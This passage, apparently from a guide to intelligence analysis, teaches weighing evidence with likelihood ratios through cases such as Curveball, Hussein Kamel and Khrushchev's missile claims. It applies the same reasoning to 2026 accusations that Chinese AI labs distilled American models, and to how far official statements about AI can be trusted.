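In 1958 and 1959 the Soviet Union stopped testing its ICBM for a long period. According to Garthoff, the Air Force took this as a sign that the missile had no problems and that the Soviets were already deploying it rapidly, while the CIA, Army and Navy thought the Soviets had run into technical problems. By 1961 the agencies recognized that the CIA, Army and Navy had been right. The CIA published Garthoff's account and was a party to the dispute, but the Soviets had deployed only a handful of missiles by then, which supports him.

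Both sides thought the pause supported what they already believed, but it could not have favored each explanation over the other. If a pause is more likely when a missile is faulty than when it is finished, everyone should think a fault more likely than they did before the pause, including people who still think the missile is probably finished.

To estimate the ratio, an analyst would have had to judge how often finished and troubled missile programs each stop testing for that long. American programs could have served only as a rough guide, because the Soviets might have tested on a different schedule. Finished missiles usually need further test flights, if only to train crews and check factory output. Say that a troubled program would pause this long 40 percent of the time and a finished one 20 percent. The ratio is then two to one in favor of trouble. An Air Force officer who had been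 80 percent sure that the missile was finished should have dropped to 67 percent, and a CIA analyst who had put the chance at 30 percent should have dropped to 18 percent.

The officer could legitimately have objected that a finished program would pause 90 percent of the time. But a finished program would then keep testing only 10 percent of the time, so continued tests would have been strong evidence that the missile was not ready. Yet when the Soviets did test, analysts took the tests as a sign of a large deployment to come. An observer who finds a program equally alarming whether it tests or stops is learning nothing from the tests.

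Neither explanation included the Soviet leaders' decision to wait for a better missile, which would have made a pause likely even if the engineers could have fixed every fault in the old one. A ratio compares only the explanations somebody has thought of, so it is worth spending a few minutes looking for another before calculating it.

### Several reports, or one report several times

When reports are independent, their ratios multiply. Five independent reports, each with a ratio of two, have a combined ratio of 32 and raise an estimate of 30 percent to about 93 percent. If all five repeat one original report, the combined ratio is still two, and the estimate should rise only to about 46 percent. Such circular reporting is dangerous because the five reports may come from different agencies and use different words, so they appear to confirm one another.

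| Separate origins behind five reports | Estimate after all five |
|---|---|
| 1 | 46% |
| 2 | 63% |
| 3 | 77% |
| 4 | 87% |
| 5 | 93% |

Two sources are not independent if an error by one makes an error by the other more likely. This can happen even if they have never spoken, because they may have the same reason to exaggerate or have read the same misleading test results. A repeated report can add evidence only if the person repeating it checked it first.

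Analysts can often find a common origin by asking each source where its information came from. Shared mistakes are a useful clue, because two independent witnesses are unlikely to misspell the same name or give the same wrong date. An oddly precise figure in several reports is another clue.

### Curveball

Curveball was the code name of Rafid Ahmed Alwan al-Janabi, an Iraqi chemical engineer who sought asylum in Germany in 1999. He told German intelligence that Iraq was making biological weapons in plants mounted on trucks. The Germans passed his account to US defense intelligence, which sent out nearly 100 reports based on it between January 2000 and September 2001. In October 2002 a National Intelligence Estimate stated that Iraq had such plants. Secretary of State Colin Powell described them to the UN Security Council in February 2003, a few weeks before the United States invaded Iraq.

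There were no mobile plants. In 2005 a presidential commission concluded that almost all of the American intelligence about them had come from Curveball, and that he had made it up.

By the hundredth report, an analyst had learned little more about whether the plants existed than from the first few. The later reports added detail, which can help an interrogator catch a contradiction, but every report still depended on one man's honesty. He had a reason to tell the story even if it was false, since an informant with valuable secrets could hope for better treatment from his hosts. His knowledge of real Iraqi facilities made the story convincing, but as a chemical engineer he would have had that knowledge whether or not the plants existed. In 2011 he admitted that he had lied, and said he had wanted to bring down Saddam Hussein.

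Powell cited four human sources in his speech, which sounded like strong corroboration. One was a defector whom US defense intelligence had already labeled a fabricator, but the people preparing the speech overlooked that warning. Another withdrew his story after the invasion.

American analysts could not easily test Curveball's account because the Germans did not let the CIA question him until 2004. But they had satellite photographs showing a wall blocking the route he said the trucks took through one site. They explained the wall as Iraqi deception. That was possible, but the wall was still more likely if he was lying than if he was telling the truth, so it should have lowered their confidence in him.

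### Does Chinese AI progress rest mainly on distillation?

In 2026 American officials argued that Chinese laboratories had caught up mainly through distillation, or training on American models' answers. If that is true, China's progress should slow sharply once American companies cut off access. But much of the evidence in this dispute is about whether Chinese laboratories queried American models on a large scale, not how much the answers helped.

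The accusations came first from American companies. Taipei Times (2026) reports that OpenAI, in a February 12 memo to a House committee, accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American laboratories. The News' *OpenAI warns US lawmakers over DeepSeek AI threat* reports that OpenAI said it had seen accounts linked to DeepSeek employees being used to find ways around its access restrictions, and that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs from OpenAI's models.

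Eleven days later, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reported more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic attributed over 13 million of these exchanges to the Chinese company MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek, using internet addresses, account data and, in some cases, information from other companies. When Anthropic released a model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

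These logs are good evidence of large-scale questioning. They cannot show what the Chinese engineers did with the answers, because the training happened on computers Anthropic could not see. Anthropic's statement that Chinese advances depend "in significant part" on American models is therefore an inference. Anthropic also used the episode to argue for chip controls it already supported, and would probably have drawn a similar conclusion from a smaller effect.

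In April the White House issued a memorandum about "industrial-scale" campaigns. Fudan University (2026), in Shanghai, interpreted the memorandum as a response to the controversy within the American industry. The same month, Yusuf Mahmood, of the America First Policy Institute, told a House committee that all the major American AI companies had accused Chinese companies of distillation attacks. His testimony brought the accusation to a new audience, but his footnotes trace back to OpenAI and Google, so they don't add a new observer.

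The strongest official claim came in September, when the NSA, CISA and FBI advisory *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) named six Chinese companies and described distillation as the "critical core" of their model development. In November an unnamed US official told Reuters that the US government believed industrial-scale distillation was the main reason the gap had narrowed (AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs*, 2026). The official was describing a government opinion that the agencies had already published, so the interview should hardly change the estimate of anyone who had read the advisory.

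The agencies may have their own intercepts or informants. But Anthropic had said in February that it was sharing technical indicators with the authorities, so the advisory may rest partly on the company's logs, though outsiders can't tell how much.

The advisory also lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), which introduced that model, is dated September 2025. Either the period or the model is wrong. This error is a reason to doubt the details of the list, but it does not refute the main accusation.

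One important detail is the agencies' claim that Moonshot extracted a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Nathan Lambert, an American researcher who builds open models, argues in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives to open models* that Fable 5 probably came too late to have had any effect. In *On Kimi K3 Its Capabilities and Related Discontents*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks that Moonshot did distill Claude, probably Fable in large part, but he agrees with Lambert that this was "nothing close to the whole story".

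### The other side of the dispute

DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026) reports that China's government rejected the accusations as baseless. It would have done so whether or not they were true, so the denial is almost worthless as evidence. Its commerce ministry also asserted that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, according to CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026). This assertion was just as predictable, but it has some separate support. In Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, Lambert writes that Nvidia's latest Nemotron models are in large part distilled from Chinese ones.

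Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work told Reuters that distillation was only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The American companies could not see how the developers use answers from American models, but these two people may have. They may also want the developers to get the credit.

The reporters also reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, which clearly didn't come from the American logs. AsiaOne describes a 2024 paper in which researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them into 10,750 training examples for an Alibaba model. Alibaba's own researchers described using OpenAI models to generate training material in 2025. These researchers had no reason to help Washington's case. The documents confirm that distillation is widespread in China, but they don't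 measure how much of the progress came from it.

Several outside researchers have tried to estimate that share. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Lambert used Anthropic's counts and judged DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible. But he estimated that Moonshot and MiniMax together had collected 150 to 400 billion tokens (the word fragments that models process), enough to improve a model meaningfully. He still doubted that distillation was crucial, because today's best models depend heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model must generate its own attempts and improve by trial and error.

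*Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, compares published experiments and offers a "weak" guess that distillation makes a tenfold disadvantage in computing power several times smaller but does not eliminate it. That would be a large contribution. But Epoch AI also relied partly on Anthropic's counts and Lambert's views, so its estimate is not independent of his.

A third argument uses the same numbers. In *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, Sokhansanj (2026) points out that DeepSeek had far fewer exchanges with Claude than Moonshot or MiniMax but still built some of China's most powerful models. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because Anthropic could count only exchanges with Claude, and OpenAI had also accused DeepSeek of using OpenAI's models. Sokhansanj's main conclusion, that nobody knows enough about how much distillation contributes, is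 more cautious and easier to defend.

Other doubters looked at the models instead. After Kimi K3 appeared, Michiel Bakker, a researcher at MIT and Google DeepMind, wrote that its results seemed "impossible to explain through distillation alone", according to The Decoder's *Just like DeepSeek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs*. That could be true even if distillation were the largest of several causes. *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (2026) goes further and argues that Chinese laboratories would not suffer greatly if they lost access to the best American models. In Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, Lambert wrote that distillation contributed to that model to "a relatively small degree" at most. He had met some of the Kimi team and admired them, and he opposes rules that would restrict open models, so he too would be inclined to play distillation down.

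Suppose an analyst starts with a 30 percent chance that distillation is the main reason for China's progress. Suppose also that American agencies and companies would stress its importance 80 percent of the time if it were the main reason and 50 percent of the time if it merely helped, so that each independent report multiplies the odds by 1.6. Counting the OpenAI memo, Anthropic's post, the White House memorandum, Mahmood's testimony, the advisory and the unnamed official's statement as six independent reports would raise the estimate to 88 percent, while counting them as one would raise it to only 41 percent.

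The right figure here is probably closer to one than to six. OpenAI and Anthropic observed different traffic, so their logs deserve separate weight on whether Chinese laboratories sent queries to American models. But both companies were guessing from the same incomplete view, and with similar interests, about whether the models' answers were the main cause of China's progress.

The reports from the two people close to Chinese developers lower the estimate. If they would call distillation just one factor 40 percent of the time when it was the main one, and 80 percent of the time when it was not, their reports have a likelihood ratio of one half, which lowers the probability that distillation was the main factor from 41 percent to 26 percent. Other analysts would choose other numbers, but they would have to be much less skeptical for "mainly" to be the best reading of the evidence, whereas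 the claim that distillation helped is hard to doubt.

An experiment would provide better evidence than more statements. Sokhansanj suggests that the US government's AI testing center study how much distillation contributes. Researchers there could train two copies of the same model, one with answers from an American model and one without, and compare them. Although the experiment would not reproduce everything a Chinese laboratory does, its result would not depend on anyone's account of what Moonshot did with Claude's answers.

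## When a source speaks against its own interest

A statement against interest is one that the source had reason not to make because it hurts the source. If China's government had confirmed the distillation accusations instead of denying them, analysts would have learned far more, because an admission would have embarrassed Beijing and given Washington grounds for new restrictions.

A statement against the source's own interest carries weight because sources seldom make one when it is false. Suppose a laboratory that is far behind its rivals would admit it 30 percent of the time, while one that is keeping up would claim to be far behind only 5 percent of the time. The likelihood ratio is six, so an analyst who had put the chance that the laboratory is far behind at 30 percent should raise it to 72 percent after an admission.

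A laboratory like this hides a real lag 70 percent of the time, so its silence is weak evidence and should lower the estimate only to 24 percent. Its admission is strong evidence only as long as the 5 percent chance of a false admission stays low. If the laboratory is also asking its government for chips, it might claim a large lag 20 percent of the time when it doesn't have one. The likelihood ratio would then be 1.5, and the same admission would raise the estimate only to 39 percent.

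### What American courts accept

American courts normally exclude hearsay, which is a statement made outside court and offered as proof of what it asserts. Federal Rule of Evidence 804(b)(3) makes an exception when the speaker is unavailable to testify and the statement was so damaging to their money, property or legal position that a reasonable person would have made it only if they believed it. In a criminal case, a statement that exposes the speaker to prosecution also needs support from the surrounding circumstances. Since December 2024, courts have also had to consider outside evidence for and against such a statement. The committee note to *Rule 804. Exceptions to the Rule Against Hearsay* gives the example of a third person who confesses to the crime. The court should consider the confession's timing, the person's motives, and any evidence that places them near the scene.

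In *Williamson v. United States* (1994), the U.S. Supreme Court had to decide how much of a confession the exception for statements against interest covers. Police had found 19 kilograms of cocaine in a car driven by Reginald Harris. Harris admitted knowing about the drugs but said they belonged to a man named Williamson. He later withdrew other parts of his story. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor wrote that each remark has to qualify separately, because "one of the most effective ways to lie is to mix falsehood with truth." Harris damaged himself by admitting that he knew about the cocaine, but not by naming Williamson, which he may have done in the hope of a shorter sentence.

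Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg and three colleagues would have excluded everything Harris said. The police had caught him with the cocaine, so his admission added little to the case against him and let him pose as a minor figure. Jensen Huang's admission about smuggled chips has some of the same weakness, because the arrests in Singapore had made a flat denial hard to sustain.

Analysts can examine each part of a statement separately, as O'Connor did, but the legal rule is too narrow for them. It counts only financial and legal harm, and a Chinese official may worry more about a demotion than a lawsuit. It also deals only with whether the speaker believed the statement, and a sincere engineer can still be wrong about how far behind a laboratory is.

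### Testing an admission

An analyst can test an apparent admission in four steps:

1. Name every audience, including people who might read a leak.
2. Ask what the speaker gains from the statement with each audience.
3. Check whether the speaker knew the cost when making it.
4. Look for a penalty that the speaker would suffer if the statement were false.

Admitting weakness can win subsidies from the speaker's own government, support an argument that export controls are unnecessary, or persuade a rival to relax. A speaker who wants one of these things may accept some embarrassment to get it.

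Asking whether a speaker would be penalized for lying is different from asking whether the statement hurts the speaker. A laboratory that says it is behind may lose customers whether or not it is telling the truth, so a large enough subsidy could make a false admission worthwhile. A penalty for lying is better at separating honest admissions from convenient ones because it falls only on speakers caught lying.

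### Chinese AI leaders on their own limits

In June 2025 Ren Zhengfei, Huawei's founder, told People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, that Huawei's chips were a generation behind American ones. He added that linking many chips together could make up for this, and that the United States had exaggerated Huawei's achievements. The interview ran on the front page while American and Chinese officials held trade talks in London. It reassured Chinese readers and gave Americans a reason to think Huawei less of a threat. The newspaper would hardly have put it on the front page if the party had expected it to do harm. Ren may have been right about the chips, but his statement deserves little extra credibility for seeming to go against Huawei's interest.

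At a Beijing conference in January 2026, Lin Junyang, who then led the technical work on Alibaba's Qwen models, told a professional audience that the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the leading American laboratories within three to five years was no more than 20 percent. He also said that serving customers used up most of his team's computing power. Alibaba sells access to Qwen, so neither remark helped to sell it, though a team leader who is short of chips might want his employer to hear them. The remark about computing power is the better evidence because it described his own team at the time and his colleagues would have known if it was wrong, while nobody can check the forecast for years.

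The most detailed admission came from Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, in a leaked record, circulating since July 2026, of a four-hour meeting with investors. *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (凤凰网科技, 2026), a Chinese technology site's digest of the record, quotes him as saying that DeepSeek had computing power equal to about 20,000 of Nvidia's H-series chips. The digest gives the lag behind the United States as 12 to 18 months. *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng says China trails US AI* (Li, 2026) gives it as six to 18 months and applies it to China's AI industry as a whole. An analyst would need to check the record before using either estimate of the lag.

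Liang was speaking to investors. DeepSeek had recently raised more than 50 billion yuan (about $7.4 billion) in its first outside funding round, including about 20 billion from Liang himself, according to 界面新闻's *DeepSeek融资会议实录* (2026). A lag of a year or more is unwelcome news to investors, but Liang blamed it on a shortage of computing power, which their money could help buy, and not on a shortage of talent. He also said that DeepSeek was chasing the Americans with a twentieth of the computing power, which is as much a boast about efficiency as a complaint about chips.

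By O'Connor's reasoning, the claim of a lag deserves some extra credence, but the explanation for it deserves very little. Jake Sullivan, who has the chip controls to defend, gives the same explanation. Both men benefit from that explanation, so their agreement supports it less than it seems to.

The leak probably did hurt DeepSeek. Within days the company told prospective investors in a second round that the signing was on hold, according to TechNews' *中美 AI 差距在「算力」非人才！梁文鋒直言引熱議，DeepSeek 新輪融資喊卡* (2026). The timing does not prove that the remarks caused the delay. Even if they did, Liang was speaking at a private meeting and may not have foreseen the leak, so the delay is weak evidence of his sincerity. It is better evidence against the idea that DeepSeek staged the leak to make Americans complacent, since doing so would have disrupted its own fundraising.

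Investors putting in billions could ask to inspect DeepSeek's hardware, so Liang would have taken a risk by misstating the number of chips. They could not check the lag so easily, and neither could he, because it depends partly on American models that nobody outside the laboratories can see. Suppose there was a 30 percent chance that he would describe a lag of a year or more if it was real, and a 10 percent chance if it was not. His statement would then be three times as likely if the lag was real, which would raise a prior estimate of 30 percent that it was real to 56 percent.

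### Delays at Moonshot and Z.ai

In November 2026, people familiar with the matter said Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or longer if it lost access to overseas computing power. A US rule restricting that access had just taken effect. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) attributes the expectation to the company but does not name the sources for it.

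An analyst cannot work out what these people gain without knowing who they are. A Moonshot employee might be preparing investors for delays or hoping that Beijing will supply chips. The owner of a data center that rents to Chinese companies might want Washington to reconsider the rule, while an official who supports it would welcome the story as a sign that it works. The forecast is also conditional, so nobody will be able to show that it was wrong if Moonshot keeps even part of its access. This claim should barely change an estimate of Moonshot's future pace.

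The same article makes a more useful claim about Z.ai, another Chinese developer. Two people said the company had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November. It instead released GLM-5.4, a model with a quarter as many parameters, and said a new design allowed it to match much larger models. One of the two blamed the delay partly on American safeguards against distillation.

That excuse is awkward for a Chinese developer because it implies that Z.ai had been counting on answers from American models. If the speaker was close to the company, the remark went against the company's interest and should slightly raise the estimated probability that distillation is the main reason for China's progress. But the remark also shifts blame for a missed deadline to outsiders, and it comes from only one person.

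### Stock-market prospectuses

Z.ai and MiniMax sold shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, which required each company to publish a prospectus describing its business. The people responsible for an untrue statement in a prospectus can be sued and prosecuted, which is not the case for most interviews.

The penalty works well for statements about the past, such as how much a company spent on computing power or how much of it came from one supplier, but badly for warnings. A company can get into trouble for leaving out a risk that later happens, but hardly ever for mentioning one that doesn't, so lawyers list everything they can think of. Suppose 95 percent of AI companies with a serious chip shortage would warn that they "may" be unable to get enough chips, and 90 percent of those without one would too. If you had put the chance that a company has a serious shortage at 30 percent, the warning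 would raise it to about 31 percent.

A change in wording is more informative. If last year's report said that export controls "may" delay new models and this year's says they "have delayed" two, the company has replaced a routine warning with a statement of fact. Someone could sue over that statement, and it is unwelcome news to shareholders.

### Chinese defense experts on their own military

*China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick 2024), a CSET study, reviewed 130 Chinese journal articles on military AI from 2020 to 2022 and concentrated on the 59 that discussed obstacles. Military authors wrote 20 of these, defense industry authors 16, and academics at civilian universities 12. Their complaints included poor sensors, fragile communications and weak testing. Many thought China was behind the United States.

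Bresnick argues that the authors were unlikely to mislead on purpose because they were writing for other Chinese defense experts. They also risked their careers if they criticized the military too openly. Most of the articles came out before the American chip controls of October 2022, so their authors had no reason to argue against those controls.

Some Chinese experts who described their country's weaknesses had something to gain at home. The vice chairman of a Chinese sensor industry alliance wrote that the quality of Chinese sensors was well below that of the best foreign ones, then called for an industrial policy to fund companies developing the materials and components. Authors at a Tsinghua University laboratory wrote that Chinese military AI was "still in its infancy" compared with that of other military powers. Bresnick thinks this may be an overstatement, and a laboratory that depends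 on research money would have a reason to exaggerate how far behind China is.

Experts at the Dalian Naval Academy made the more mundane complaint that the military keeps some of its data on paper and seldom digitizes it. This is better evidence than the remark about infancy, because the experts had less to gain from it and readers in the navy would know whether it was true. Several authors also pointed out that China lacks combat data because it has not fought a war in more than four decades. That is an important weakness, but they revealed little by mentioning it, since everybody already knew how long China had gone without a war.

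Because open criticism is risky, Bresnick also counted recommendations as signs of weakness. If an author urged the military to develop better data processing, Bresnick took this as evidence that its data processing needed work. This inference is reasonable up to a point, but researchers recommend more research even in fields where their country leads. Counting similar recommendations in American military journals would give an idea of how many to expect from a military that is ahead.

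More than three-quarters of the 59 articles appeared in journals run by the military, the defense industry or other government bodies. The editors presumably found these criticisms acceptable. More damaging ones may have gone unpublished, so an analyst should not treat the published problems as a complete list.

### Hussein Kamel

Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, ran Iraq's weapons programs until he defected to Jordan on August 8, 1995. Two weeks later he talked for about three hours with two UN inspectors and an official of the International Atomic Energy Agency. *Note for the File*, the UNSCOM/IAEA record of the conversation, quotes him as saying he had ordered the destruction of Iraq's chemical weapons. "All weapons - biological, chemical, missile, nuclear were destroyed," he added. He also described what Iraq had kept, including missile blueprints, computer disks and two hidden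 launchers.

The Iraq Inquiry's *UK Iraq strategy 1990 to 2000* reports that Iraq did not admit until that July that it had produced biological agents in bulk, and that it still denied putting them into weapons. After Kamel defected, Iraq conceded that its declarations had been deliberately misleading and handed over a large amount of new information. This made him famous as the man who had exposed Iraq's lies.

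Revealing secret weapons programs hurt Saddam and made Kamel more valuable to his hosts. Saying that the weapons were gone made Kamel less valuable to them and helped Saddam, because it made the threat seem smaller and gave him an argument for lifting sanctions. It was therefore a statement against Kamel's interest, though only partly, because he had run the programs himself and having ordered the destruction made him look better. He was also muddled about the timing, telling the inspectors that the destruction had happened after inspections began and, moments later, that it was done before they came.

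American officials later used only the part of Kamel's story that suited their case. FAIR, an American media-watch group, collected examples from the months before the 2003 invasion of Iraq. President George W. Bush said the defection had forced Iraq to admit making more than 30,000 liters of anthrax and other agents, and Colin Powell cited it in connection with four tons of the nerve agent VX. Neither mentioned that Kamel had also said Iraq destroyed its weapons. Newsweek reported that claim less than a month before the invasion, adding that the inspectors had kept it quiet to bluff Saddam into disclosing more. A CIA spokesman called Newsweek's report "incorrect, bogus, wrong, untrue". Two days later a copy of the interview record was on the internet.

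Rolf Ekeus, the chief inspector at the interview, called Kamel "a consummate liar" and said Iraq could not have destroyed everything in 1991, because inspectors themselves destroyed large stocks of chemical weapons after that. Scott Ritter, who led the inspectors' investigation of the defection, replied that Kamel had meant the weapons Iraq never declared. Ritter's reading makes more sense, since Kamel's own organization had handed the declared weapons over to the inspectors.

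Tim Dowse, a former British intelligence official, told the Iraq Inquiry that there was some doubt whether Kamel was in a position to know about the chemical weapons. The doubt was fair, because Kamel said he had given the order, but he might not have known whether everyone obeyed it. Dowse also said that Kamel's account of Iraqi deception "very much coloured our approach thereafter".

After the invasion, American investigators concluded that Iraq's capability "was essentially destroyed in 1991" (quoted in Emptywheel's *The Iraq Survey Group Leads Its Witness, Saddam Hussein*, 2009). According to CounterPunch (2004), The Washington Post later obtained a letter that the head of the Iraqi office dealing with inspectors wrote five days after the defection. The letter confirmed that Iraq had destroyed its biological weapons in the summer of 1991.

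The CIA reviewed its mistakes in a 2006 document that the National Security Archive (2012) got the agency to release. In a passage quoted by Time, the CIA wrote that once a party has proved an effective deceiver, that knowledge "becomes a heavy factor" in an analyst's calculations. Kamel himself had supplied much of the proof of deception, which made it harder for analysts to believe him when he said the weapons were gone.

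Suppose an analyst in 1995 had put the chance that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared weapons at 20 percent. Allowing for Kamel's wish to look good and for orders that nobody carried out, suppose the analyst also judged that Kamel would have said the weapons were destroyed 80 percent of the time if it was true and 20 percent if it was false. Because he was four times as likely to say it if it was true, his statement would have raised the estimate to 50 percent. Inspectors would still have needed to search, but officials could not honestly have cited Kamel on how much Iraq had made without adding that he said it had been destroyed.

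## Reading official statements

Most official statements about AI carry no penalty for the speaker if they are false. A minister can announce that the country leads the world, or that a human will always control its weapons, and face no immediate consequences if neither is true. Economists call such statements cheap talk. A costly signal is an act or statement that would harm someone who did not mean it, such as letting foreign inspectors into a data center. Most government communication is cheap talk, but some of it is true, so analysts need to know when they can learn from it.

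### What costless words can convey

In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much a biased expert can tell a listener who knows about the bias. Suppose an official knows how many months the country's AI is behind, and a listener thinks any lag from zero to 20 months is equally likely. The listener wants to know the true lag, but the official wants the listener to believe it is two months longer than it is, perhaps because a longer lag would bring in more money.

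An exact figure is useless here, because if the listener believed it, the official would always add two months. But the official can still truthfully call a lag under six months "short" and a longer one "long". The listener takes "short" to mean three months, the middle of the range from zero to six, and "long" to mean 13. An official whose country is exactly six months behind would like the listener to believe eight, and both estimates are five months away from that. If the lag is smaller, "short" brings the listener closer to what the official wants, and if it is larger, "long" does, so the official has no reason to lie. If the official wanted to add five months or more, the listener could learn nothing from anything the official said.

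Cheap talk can inform listeners when the two sides' interests are close enough, which varies by subject. Two nuclear powers may deceive each other about their missiles, but both want to avoid mistaking an accident for an attack, so each has good reason to tell the truth about an accident. A second audience can also keep a speaker honest. A Chinese official who exaggerates to impress foreign buyers may provoke tighter American chip controls, so he also has a reason to understate, which partly offsets the temptation to exaggerate. Lying may also hurt the speaker if listeners can check the statement later and will remember the result.

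The political scientist Robert Jervis drew a different distinction, between signals and indices, in *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970). A signal is a statement or action whose meaning depends on an understanding between sender and receiver, such as a diplomatic note. A dishonest government can send one as easily as an honest one can. An index is a statement or action that observers believe to be inseparable from what a government really has or wants, which makes it hard to fake. Missile test flights are an index because a country cannot perfect a missile without them.

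Observers can be wrong about that link, and a government that learns what foreigners watch for can sometimes stage it. American analysts used the bombers flown over Moscow in 1955 to gauge production, although the Soviet air force could put every aircraft it had into one display.

### Khrushchev on missiles and on troops

On February 5, 1959, Khrushchev announced that "we have organized the mass production of intercontinental ballistic missiles". This was false, and in mid-1960 the Soviet Union had four launchers. According to Parkinson and Potter, a June 1959 paper by two CIA analysts, Edward Proctor and Roland Inlow, accepted the start of mass production as fact. Inlow had already accepted that claim in a January memorandum for the White House, so the speech was not the origin of their belief.

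In January 1960 Khrushchev announced that he would cut the Soviet armed forces, which he said numbered 3,624,000, by a third. The US estimate at the time was 4,325,000, about 19 percent higher, but in this case Khrushchev's figure was right.

The same man made both statements, eleven months apart, so a reader could not have used a letter grade for his reliability to tell them apart. The wording helped somewhat. He claimed "mass production" without giving a number, a date or a factory, and a plant turning out two missiles a month might have qualified. He gave the troop figure to the nearest thousand. Anyone can invent a precise number, but a skeptic can at least try to check it.

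The CIA took less than four months to test Khrushchev's figure. According to Garthoff, some people in the agency suspected it was correct, and Allen Dulles, the director, ordered a special estimate. The armed services first responded with even higher totals than before, but could not justify many of the details when the CIA asked. The Air Force had focused on counting aircraft and the Navy on counting ships, and neither had paid much attention to the number of men. The Army had a reasonable count of Soviet divisions but good evidence of their manpower only in East Germany, where the Soviets kept them unusually full. Analysts had assumed that divisions averaged 70 percent of full strength, but the real average was about half that. In May 1960 all the services accepted that Khrushchev's figure was "substantially correct".

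To assess the missile claim, the CIA asked the branch that monitored Soviet broadcasts to analyze Moscow's statements about rockets. Comparing these boasts with each other was unlikely to expose a false one. Missile tests were a better guide. In November 1958, a panel of outside experts expected 20 to 30 more Soviet ICBM tests by the following July. When it met again in August 1959, it had counted only 15. The panel concluded that the program was moving at a "deliberate" pace and that the Soviets could deploy only ten missiles in the short term. It still thought the force could reach 400 to 500 missiles by late 1962, so the test count corrected its view of the program's pace much more than its view of the force's eventual size.

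Khrushchev also had different purposes in the two statements. In February 1959 he was partway through a six-month ultimatum over Berlin, and claiming a large missile force would have made his threats more frightening whether or not the force existed. His motive in 1960 is less clear. He could have overstated the size of the army to make the cut look more generous, or understated it to hide soldiers. His figure was about 700,000 below the American one, so he had at least not overstated it. The officers who had to carry out the cut would also have noticed if his figure was false.

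The Americans at first did almost the opposite of what these tests call for. They accepted the vague boast, which fitted their estimate, and most of them doubted the precise figure because it conflicted with that estimate. But even when a statement about the present is true, the promise that comes with it may not be kept. In July 1961, during another crisis over Berlin, Khrushchev suspended the troop cut.

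### Five questions for a Chinese document

1. **Who issued it?** The national legislature, the State Council (China's cabinet), a ministry and a state newspaper do not speak with the same authority. The claim in China Daily that the performance gap had shrunk to 3 percent came from Bloomberg Intelligence, the research arm of an American company. The Chinese editors contributed only the decision to print it.
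2. **How authoritative is it?** Laws and regulations bind companies. "Opinions" and "plans" tell officials what to work toward, and a professor at a state university may be speaking for nobody else.
3. **Who is the audience?** An instruction to provincial governments has to be clear enough for them to follow. A speech to foreign diplomats does not.
4. **What changed from the last version?** In April 2023, draft Chinese rules for generative AI required companies to guarantee that their training data were true and accurate. The final rules, in July, required only effective measures to make the data better. A reader who saw only the final text would not know that the regulators had retreated.
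5. **Did money or enforcement follow?** Budgets, inspections and fines cost a government something, so they are better evidence of its priorities than the announcement.

The State Council's opinions on "AI Plus", published in August 2025, are a good test of the procedure. They call for using AI in science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. The targets are for more than 70 percent of the country to be using AI devices, agents and similar applications by 2027, and more than 90 percent by 2030.

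The State Council heads the executive branch, so officials everywhere have to take the document seriously. But the document is a set of opinions, and companies face no penalty for ignoring it. The State Council addressed it to provincial governments and its own ministries, and put the national planning agency in charge of coordination. Foreigners could read it, but they were not the main audience.

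The change from earlier versions is informative. "AI Plus" first appeared in the premier's annual report in March 2024 as little more than a slogan, and 17 months later it had targets and an agency responsible for them. The 2017 plan is a less direct comparison because it promised a world-leading position and set targets for industry size, whereas the 2025 opinions set targets for use. The older goal may still stand, since a government can add a priority without dropping another.

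Ministries followed quickly. In September 2025 the planning agency and the energy regulator issued their own AI plan, which called for at least five specialized models in serious use in power, coal, oil and gas by 2027. The industry ministry issued a plan for manufacturing in January 2026. These plans are still only documents, so they show that the ministries complied more than that they spent money. The state set up an AI investment fund of about 60 billion yuan in January 2025, seven months before the opinions, so an analyst should not count that money as a result of them.

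The opinions are therefore good evidence that China's leaders want officials to spread AI through the economy, but weak evidence that 70 percent of people or firms will use it in 2027. The drafters did not define how to measure the rate, and the local officials who will report it have an interest in reporting success. Because the opinions are about adoption, they cannot settle whether China is also racing to build general AI.

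### When an American official changes the yardstick

The same questions apply to statements by American officials. In 1959 Neil McElroy, the secretary of defense, testified that the Soviets could soon have three times as many missiles as the United States. In January 1960 McElroy's successor, Thomas Gates, told a House committee that there was no missile gap.

A reader who asks what had changed from the last version will see that the two men were partly answering different questions. According to Gates, the intelligence agencies used to estimate what the Soviets could build and now estimated what they intended to build. Lyndon Johnson, then a senator, opened a hearing a week later by demanding to know why the "yardstick" had changed. Dulles answered that the new estimate also rested on additional CIA evidence. The low count of missile tests was new, which supported his answer. But the public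 could not have told from the two secretaries' statements how much of the good news came from Soviet behavior and how much from a change of definition.

Gates was right that there was no gap in the Soviets' favor, but the estimate behind the statement was far too high. An official's correct conclusion therefore doesn't prove that the numbers behind it are sound.

### What Trump and Xi agreed about AI

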